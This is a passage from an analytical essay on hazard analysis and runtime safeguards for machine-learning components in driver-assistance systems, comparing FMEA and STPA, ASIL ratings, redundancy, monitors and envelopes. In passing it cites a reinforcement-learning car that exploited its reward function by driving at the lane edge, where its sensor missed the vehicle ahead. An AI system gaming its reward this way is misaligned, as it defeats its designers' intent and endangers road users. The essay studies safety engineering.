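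For the FMEA, the analyst gave each failure three scores from 1 to 5, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplied them into a risk priority number. These are three of the 21 rows:

| Part | How it fails | Cause | Effect | Risk priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability estimator | Gets the probability wrong | Software defect | Risk of hitting the vehicle in front | 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 |
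| Radar and camera | Give wrong readings | Software defect or device failure | The driver gets no warning | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| Brake system | Does not switch from manual to automatic braking | Software defect in handling events or queues | Improper braking and a possible crash | 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 |

For the STPA, another analyst started from a diagram of who sends commands to whom. For each command he asked whether it would be dangerous if the controller did not give it, gave it when it was unsafe, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped it too soon. Only then did he look for causes:

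| Command | How it becomes unsafe | Result | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision assessment, to the brake controller | Missing or late | The car does not avoid the collision | The estimator fails, or the signal is lost or delayed |
| Collision assessment, to the brake controller | Sent too early | The car brakes without need | The collision controller has an incomplete process model |
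| Reduce engine torque | Missing or late | The car skids or hits a road divider | The brake controller has an incomplete process model, or the signal is lost or delayed |

The second STPA row is the phantom braking from HARA. None of the 21 FMEA rows lists it as a failure mode, although Sulaman and colleagues use false brake activation as an example when they explain how FMEA works. FMEA could evidently have found it, but the analyst didn't write it down.

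Neither table would help much with a trained detector. In the FMEA, the cause would change from "software defect" to something like "model error". In the STPA, "incomplete process model" accurately describes a computer that registers an occupied road as empty, but it doesn't identify dark coats as a possible cause.

Sharma and colleagues ran an STPA on emergency braking for a driverless car. One accident they listed is the car braking so hard that it injures its passengers without a collision. One unsafe control action they listed is a brake command that arrives on time but is too weak.

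The analysts also had trouble categorising obstacles. They first sorted them into vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, stationary objects and so on, until someone pointed out that wind can blow a dustbin into the road. They settled on "mobile" and "immobile", but a mailbox changes category if the wind tears it from its bolts. This is the same problem as specifying a pedestrian, and using STPA helped the analysts notice it but did not solve it.

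The analysis also assumes, among other things, that the brake has access to predictions of where other road users are going. Uber's car had such predictions, but they were wrong.

### Which method found more

In Sulaman and colleagues' study, the FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22. The two analysts worked from the same documents and spent roughly the same time, though nobody measured it precisely. The analyst who did the FMEA had not seen the STPA results, which came from an earlier study.

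Sulaman and colleagues report 13 hazards in common, 9 that only STPA found and 8 that only FMEA found, for a total of 30. The 9 should be 11. Two of the STPA hazards each match a pair of FMEA hazards, so the 13 FMEA hazards in common correspond to only 11 on the STPA side. The percentages in the study also fit 11. Converted into numbers of hazards, they give this breakdown, in which one hazard can belong to several types:

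| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sulaman and colleagues conclude that STPA and FMEA give similar results and complement each other. As Leveson's account predicts, STPA found interaction hazards that FMEA missed, but only two. It also listed causes in more detail, especially for communication errors. However, FMEA ranks hazards by risk and STPA does not.

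The bottom row is the most worrying for behavioural hazards. The system warns a driver, waits for a response and lets the driver override the brakes, yet neither analyst recorded any human errors. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system may not involve much human input, but such an analysis ought to consider a driver who has learned to rely on the warnings.

The study is small, and its design can't separate the effects of the methods from those of the analysts. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, and the STPA analyst had 5 years of research experience. Deciding which hazards match also takes judgement. The study counts "Radar and camera give wrong readings" as found only by FMEA and "incorrect input from the object detection system" as found only by STPA, but these look like the same hazard. A failure to activate the brakes (FMEA) and a missing brake signal (STPA)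 also look like the same hazard.

There was also no independent list of hazards to check the results against. A rough estimate is possible all the same. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If the two analyses were independent and every hazard were equally easy to find, the same calculation would give

$$N \approx \frac{n_{\text{STPA}} \times n_{\text{FMEA}}}{n_{\text{both}}} = \frac{22 \times 19}{11} = 38$$

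where the 21 FMEA hazards count as 19 because of the two pairs. That leaves about 8 hazards that neither analyst found. If the two doubtful pairs above are really matches, the figure drops to about 4. Both numbers are probably too low, because some hazards are hard for anybody to think of, whatever the method.

Earlier comparisons favoured STPA more clearly. Sulaman and colleagues describe one for HTV, a Japanese cargo spacecraft, in which STPA identified every cause the traditional analyses had found, and others. In another, on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were in neither of the two official documents. However, Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who had helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons between it and methods such as FMEA.

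Sharma and colleagues repeat a stronger claim from the STPA literature, that the causes STPA identifies are a superset of those that other techniques identify. The 8 hazards that only FMEA found are hard to reconcile with this claim, even allowing for the loose matching. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) instead discusses combining the methods. It compares the four on an emergency brake, using a model of how readily people accept and use a technology, which doesn't measure how many hazards each method misses.

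### Trials on machine learning

Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with ML components. According to their table, only 2 include the development process in the analysis. The others model the car or robot in operation. An analyst using such a model can see that a trained component might give the wrong command, but not what in its training would cause this.

Qi and colleagues therefore extend STPA as DeepSTPA and try it on an emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary STPA finds only that the learned component "does not provide the correct action signal". In DeepSTPA they treat the developers as controllers too, whose commands include the reward function and the simulated scenarios. The unsafe control actions then include "incomplete reward function design" and "wrong hyperparameter setting" (a hyperparameter is a setting that developers choose for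 the training run). They also trace the signal through the network's layers, and one problem they list there is a filter too coarse to pick up important details.

Of these analyses, this one comes closest to the 2017 argument, because an analyst now has to consider the reward function before release. But the category "incomplete" only prompts the analyst to look for omissions and does not identify them. A reviewer who knows that a reward function may be incomplete may still not discover that a car can avoid detection by its own distance sensor.

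One of the proposed remedies could make things worse. If the agent receives rewards too rarely to learn from, Qi and colleagues recommend reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide it. Knox and colleagues warn against giving the agent such hints about how to drive unless the designers can guarantee that they are harmless.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, but the evidence is their own rating. They judge that STPA identifies hazards "partially" and takes little time, while DeepSTPA identifies them "comprehensively" but takes a lot of time. They don't count the hazards or have anyone else repeat the analysis. Analysts can already include developers in the control diagram under Leveson's account of STPA, so the need for a new name is also debatable.

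Researchers have also applied FMEA and STPA well outside engineering, to the development of text-to-image models (*Beyond the ML Model*, 2023). They carried out three analyses with each method, one per scope, and the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. They followed the original procedures without adapting them to look for social or ethical risks. They warn that results can differ drastically with the scope an analyst chooses. Scope matters for cars as well, because an analyst who considers only the emergency brake will not find what the driver does after a year of relying on it.

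### FMEA inside a wider framework

Khlaaf's objection to using FMEA for AI is more general. Engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, whereas software failures are systematic. An analyst who focuses on parts also misses failures that emerge only when the parts work together. She thinks these objections apply even more to ML models because of their scale, complexity and unpredictability.

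The collision-avoidance study only partly supports this. Its FMEA found 13 of the 19 software hazards by the count above, so the method can find hazards in software. But most rows give the cause as just "software defect", which is too vague to help a programmer much, and FMEA found no interaction hazard that STPA had missed.

Khlaaf also gives the best reply to her own objection, which is that FMEA is meant to catch defects in components and to be used within a broader framework that covers the whole system's behaviour. ISO 26262 has such a framework, with HARA at the top and FMEA further down. So FMEA's inability to catch a system-level hazard on its own is not a fair reason to reject the standard.

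For the broader framework, she recommends building on MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, and assessing an AI system separately for each set of conditions in which people will use it. She leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, because an ML model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

The reply depends on analysts finding the hazard at the upper level of the framework and passing it down. If HARA omits a hazard, or rates it too low to need an ASIL, the lower levels have no safety goal for it under ISO 26262.

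### A component that needed no ASIL

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm illustrate how this can happen in a driver-assistance system. Their example is a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on certain roads. An AI perception component decides whether the car is on such a road.

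Suppose the car is on an ordinary road that runs close to a motorway and looks like one. The component wrongly locates the car on the motorway, the car offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

In the HARA, Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), E2 (low exposure) and C2 (normally controllable). The ratings add up to 6, one short of ASIL A, so the event is classed as QM (ordinary quality management). They add that the event is "not safety relevant" because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is safe.

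The engineers then analyse the same feature under ISO 21448. Severity and controllability are again S2 and C2, but this analysis has no exposure rating to lower the total. Since both ratings are above zero, they have to assess the residual risk. A cause tree leads back to a possible learning problem in the model.

The QM rating follows from applying the table correctly. Half of the 36 combinations of severity, exposure and controllability are rated QM, and a hazard with S1 and C1 is rated QM however often the situation occurs. Abbaspour and colleagues criticise engineers who take QM to mean harmless, which it was never supposed to mean, and leave QM components out of further safety analysis.

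Still, the rating depends heavily on its assumptions. If a driver with both hands off the wheel can hardly avoid the crash, C2 becomes C3 and the event needs ASIL A. The exposure rating is an average over many drivers, most of whom seldom use a road like this one. Someone who commutes along it is in the situation every day, and because a trained model tends to repeat its mistakes in the same place, the car may offer the feature there every morning. Changing E2 to E4 while keeping C2 raises the sum to 8, which gives ASIL B.

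Even then, a higher ASIL guards only against malfunctions, and the component may have none.

The case is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The paper calls it a real-world case study but reports no crash and no measured error rate, and it only assumes that the residual risk exceeds the acceptable limit. The case does show that two standards can treat the same event differently, so a team that stops after the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) may never ask how often the component is wrong about the road.

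Asking that question leads to requirements that are hard to get right. Abbaspour and colleagues propose, as a proof of concept, that the component classify the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also want it to compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, the minimum rate gives 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The first requirement would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, while the second allows only one.

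## Can redundancy and monitoring contain the hazards whatever their cause?

Analysis before release can cover only the hazards that someone has thought of. Engineers who work with fault-based standards can respond by assuming that the ML component will sometimes be wrong and surrounding it with conventional safety mechanisms that prevent harm. It then matters less whether a missed pedestrian comes from a fault, a residual error or a badly chosen reward.

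Such guards are normal in functional safety. Under IEC 61508, engineers reduce risk first by inherently safe design, then with guards and protective devices, and last with information for users. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) places functional safety in the second step.

A simple formula shows how much a guard helps:

$$\lambda_{\text{harm}} = \lambda_{\text{wrong}}\,(1 - c\,r)$$

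Here $\lambda_{\text{wrong}}$ is how often the ML component gives an output that would cause harm, $c$ is the share of these outputs that the guard detects, and $r$ is the share of detected cases in which its reaction prevents the harm. Suppose the component gives such an output once in 1,000 hours. With $c = 0.999$ and $r = 1$, harm occurs once in a million hours. With the same $c$ but $r = 0.95$, it occurs about once in 20,000 hours.

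This approach is appealing because the formula has no term for the cause of a wrong output. But a guard may detect nearly all the wrong outputs from one cause and hardly any from another.

### A second detector

Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and reports a pedestrian who isn't there in 1 of 1,000 situations. Engineers add one or two more detectors that are equally good and fail independently. The result depends on how they combine them:

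| The car brakes if a pedestrian is reported by | Pedestrians missed | Phantom detections |
|---|---|---|
| The only detector | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Both of two | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| At least two of three | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 330,000 |

Adding a second detector reduces either missed detections or false alarms but increases the other, whereas adding a third reduces both. This helps explain why Werling and colleagues combine the outputs of a camera, a radar and a lidar by voting.

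All these figures hold only if the detectors err independently. If the second detector misses half of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the "either of two" rule misses 1 pedestrian in 200, 50 times the rate in the table.

### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 gives credit for redundancy through a procedure called ASIL decomposition. If two independent elements can each meet a safety requirement without the other, engineers may develop them to lower integrity levels than the requirement would otherwise demand. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two elements must add up to the level of the original requirement. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

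To claim that two elements are independent, engineers have to look for two kinds of dependent failure. In a common-cause failure, one event disables both elements, as when two computers share a power supply. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes the other to fail.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes applying decomposition to AI by pairing an AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor, developed to ASIL B for example, and a verified way of reaching a safe state. But if the monitor is developed to ASIL B, the AI component must also meet ASIL B, and the monitor was added because the software rules are hard to apply to such components. Engineers could develop the AI component as QM only if the monitor were developed to ASIL D and could meet the safety requirement even when the AI component is wrong.

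### Programs that fail together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested the assumption of independence on hand-written software. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, without working together. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs.

Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number expected if failures were independent, because some inputs were hard for many of the programmers.

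Trained models also share errors. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared the mistakes made by image-recognition networks and by people. Networks with different architectures made very similar mistakes, but the overlap between their mistakes and people's was little more than expected by chance. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of the more accurate models were highly correlated even when they came from different companies.

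Neither study measured pedestrian detectors in cars, but their results give reason to doubt that a second camera network from another supplier would be independent of the first. Radar is a better candidate because it doesn't depend on the colour of a pedestrian's coat. An attentive driver is also a better candidate than a second camera network.

To make redundant models more diverse, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware (the full text is also available in an identical adoption by the Bureau of Indian Standards, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, 2024). Developers who rely on redundancy should also use simulation to demonstrate that the networks have no common-cause failures. But a simulation can reveal a shared weakness only in the situations it includes.

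### A monitor for unfamiliar inputs

An input monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data, and rejects the detector's answer if it does not. Engineers cannot rely on the detector's own confidence score for this. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) points out that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, particularly when conditions differ from those in training. Running a network many times with random parts switched off, and measuring how much the answers vary, gives a better estimate of uncertainty. One implementation the paper cites, for a network that steers a car, needs 128 runs for each estimate, which would mean 3,840 runs a second at 30 images a second.

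Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built a cheaper monitor into an emergency brake called SMIRK and published the complete safety case for its ML component. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. It works as follows:

1. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision.
2. If this is less than 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
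3. If the network finds one, a second network, an autoencoder, compresses the image by about 97 per cent and tries to reconstruct it. Because it has practised only on the training images, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. A large difference between original and copy means that SMIRK rejects the detection.
4. A set of hand-written rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian who flies.
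5. If the detection passes all the checks, the car brakes at full power.

The conditions are deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on about 209,000 simulated images. These are the main results:

| Measure | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|
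| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five frames with at least two misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone failed the requirement of at most 0.1 per cent false detections, but adding the monitor brought the rate well below that limit. About half of the detector's false detections were pyramids, which the monitor rejected. Most of the remaining ones were distant children whom the detector had found but placed in a badly fitting box, so braking for them would have been correct.

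In exchange, the system missed almost 18 times as many nearby pedestrians, though its miss rate stayed under the limit of 7 per cent. It is less clear whether the system meets the third requirement, which limits repeated misses. These matter because misses in successive frames tend to occur together. Borg and colleagues' requirement allows two or more misses in only 1 per cent of five-frame sequences, but their table of results applies a limit of 3 per cent. The detector alone meets both limits, but with the monitor the system meets only the looser one.

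### The road worker

The extra misses were concentrated on one figure. The test images contain three kinds of pedestrian, and the only adult man among them is a road worker. The training images show two other men and a woman, none of them dressed for road work. These are the numbers of misses for each figure, at all distances:

| Pedestrian | Images | Missed by the detector | Missed with the monitor |
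|---|---|---|---|
| Male road worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The road worker accounts for 92 per cent of the 2,762 extra misses, all of which were within 50 metres of the car. The detector had usually recognised him, but the monitor rejected him, presumably because he looked unlike anyone in the training images. Nothing malfunctioned. The monitor is meant to guard against gaps in the training data by rejecting unfamiliar images, but here rejection means that the car does not brake.

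SMIRK also never brakes for an object after rejecting it in a single frame, so the problem could be worse in an actual drive than the share of affected images suggests. The problem did not appear in the simulated drives. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. SMIRK also ignored the cubes, cones and other shapes in all 13 scenarios that included them. But only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios involved the road worker, too few to reveal a problem that affects about 4 per cent of his images.

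Whether it was worth missing more pedestrians to reduce phantom braking depends on the driver. Borg and colleagues considered a missed pedestrian easy to control because the driver can brake, and phantom braking almost impossible to control. On that view the trade-off makes sense, provided that the driver is watching the road. An automated car without a driver could instead slow down for any unfamiliar object in its path.

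An input monitor would also do little about failures that occur when the image looks ordinary, such as those caused by a flipped bit in the detector's memory or a residual error on a familiar kind of pedestrian. For those causes, $c$ may be close to zero.

### Rules for the detector's output

Yang and Wang monitor the detector's output. Their system is called FAME, for Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment, and has no connection with the European taxonomy of the same name. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language called signal temporal logic, and a program turns the rule into a small monitor. One of their example rules is

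$$G\big((\text{dist} < 30 \wedge \text{is\_ped}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf} > 0.8)\big)$$

$G$ means "always" and $F_{[0,\,0.1]}$ means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". Whenever an object is a pedestrian less than 30 metres away, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds.

Yang and Wang tested a monitor with a somewhat different rule, which requires any object that the detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They used a standard detector, YOLOv4, in the driving simulator CARLA. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In another 100 with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed in 31, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. In one scenario, low sun blinded the camera and a pedestrian disappeared from the output for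 12 frames. The monitor detected this failure because the detector had been tracking the pedestrian just before. The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the computing time that the detector needed.

These samples are too small to give precise rates. With 29 of 31 failures caught, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 99 per cent. Yang and Wang calculate that false alarms could occur in as many as 3.6 per cent of ordinary scenarios. If a scenario lasts a minute, that is about two false alarms an hour, far too many for a monitor that applies the brakes.

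The 93.5 per cent figure is also hard to interpret because Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. A pedestrian whom the detector never recognises doesn't break a rule about objects classified as pedestrians. In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must never classify a true pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another reliable way to identify them, which would make the detector largely unnecessary.

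### Limiting what the car may do

A third kind of guard, the envelope, restricts the car's actions to a range that conventional software considers safe. Suppose the road ahead is clear for $d$ metres, the car's speed is $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at least $b$ metres per second squared. Its safety margin is the clear distance minus the stopping distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A trained model may drive without restriction while the margin $h$, the distance $d$ to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, is large. When $h$ falls to a small reserve that allows for brake delay, a conventional controller takes over and brakes fully. If the obstacle is stationary, $d$ and the stopping distance then both shrink at the car's speed $v$, so $h$ stays constant and the car stops in time. TR 5469 recommends this approach, which control engineers call a barrier function, for systems that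 cannot respond instantly.

The envelope comes closest to containing hazards regardless of cause, because its guarantee holds whatever led the model to drive too fast. But the guarantee depends on $b$ and $d$ being right. At 90 km/h, a car that can brake at 6 metres per second squared stops in 52 metres. If snow reduces its deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 156 metres.

A sensor has to measure the distance $d$. An example is the car that learned to drive at the edge of its lane, where its narrow-beam sensor missed the vehicle in front. An envelope that uses a separate wide-beam radar will prevent the car from driving too close, even if nobody has found the flaw in the reward function. But if the envelope uses the same narrow beam, it will also miss the vehicle and permit the exploit.

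Engineers also have to decide how cautious the envelope should be. An envelope based on the assumption that any object near the road might enter the lane would have slowed Uber's test car in Tempe, but it would also make cars slow for everyone standing at a kerb. As the Bureau of Indian Standards text notes, limits that are too tight make the ML component behave like the limiter, which leaves little reason to have the ML component.

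### How TR 5469 grades AI

TR 5469 classifies AI in two ways, by its role and by how well engineers can assure it. It gives these levels for the role:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, can make automated decisions | A network decides whether to brake for a pedestrian |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, makes no automated decisions | A network diagnoses a worn brake sensor |
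| B1, B2 | Used only during development, for a function that can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automated decisions | A tool helps to design the brake controller |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A driving network's mistakes trigger a conventional emergency brake |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A music recommender runs on a separate computer |

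TR 5469's second classification has three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under the existing standards. They need additional methods for Class II, which they can identify. Nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. A single system can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

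Under TR 5469, Class II technology needs additional requirements at levels A1 to C, and no adequate requirements are known for Class III at those levels. Level D is the only level where the existing standards are enough for every class, even for a model that keeps learning while in use.

Putting a conventional guard around a driving network can move the network from level A1 to level C, because the guard becomes the safety function. Reaching level D is much harder. TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If a guard fails 1 in every 1,000 times it is triggered, and the network triggers it once every 100 hours, harm occurs once every 100,000 hours. If a retrained network triggers the same guard once every 10 hours, harm occurs ten times as often. Engineers therefore still need evidence about the network itself.

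TR 5469 gives information but sets no requirements. BSI says the existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, so a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is developing a successor, TS 22440. It began as a single document but is now a series, and ISO/IEC registered Part 1 on 6 May 2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page for the German version, Part 1 will set requirements, including some for conventional functions that guard a system that uses AI. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice on Part 2, describes it as guidance. Part 3 will give examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

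### After the alarm

Detecting a wrong output helps only if the car can still respond safely. Yang and Wang's rule covers pedestrians within 30 metres. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 16 metres, so an alarm at 30 metres leaves some time to react. At 70 km/h, the car needs about 32 metres, so it cannot stop in time even if it brakes instantly.

Yang and Wang describe three possible reactions: the car can make a controlled stop, carry on more slowly with a larger gap to the car in front, or switch to a backup, preferably a simple one without AI. Their experiment covered detection but not these reactions. Stopping is usually safe in an empty street but can be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. A backup controller can keep the car moving, but if it relies on the same sun-blinded camera, it cannot detect the road either.

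Many systems react by asking the driver to take over, so $r$ depends on a driver who may have grown complacent. TR 5469 warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice, and the driver, unaware of the ice, takes control.

Driver complacency is also a hazard in itself. The formula includes only the ML component's wrong outputs, so it omits complacency. A monitor detects no fault in a component that works as specified, even if nobody is watching the road. Protecting an inattentive driver requires a different mechanism, such as a camera that checks where the driver is looking or a separate emergency brake for obstacles the first system was not designed to detect.
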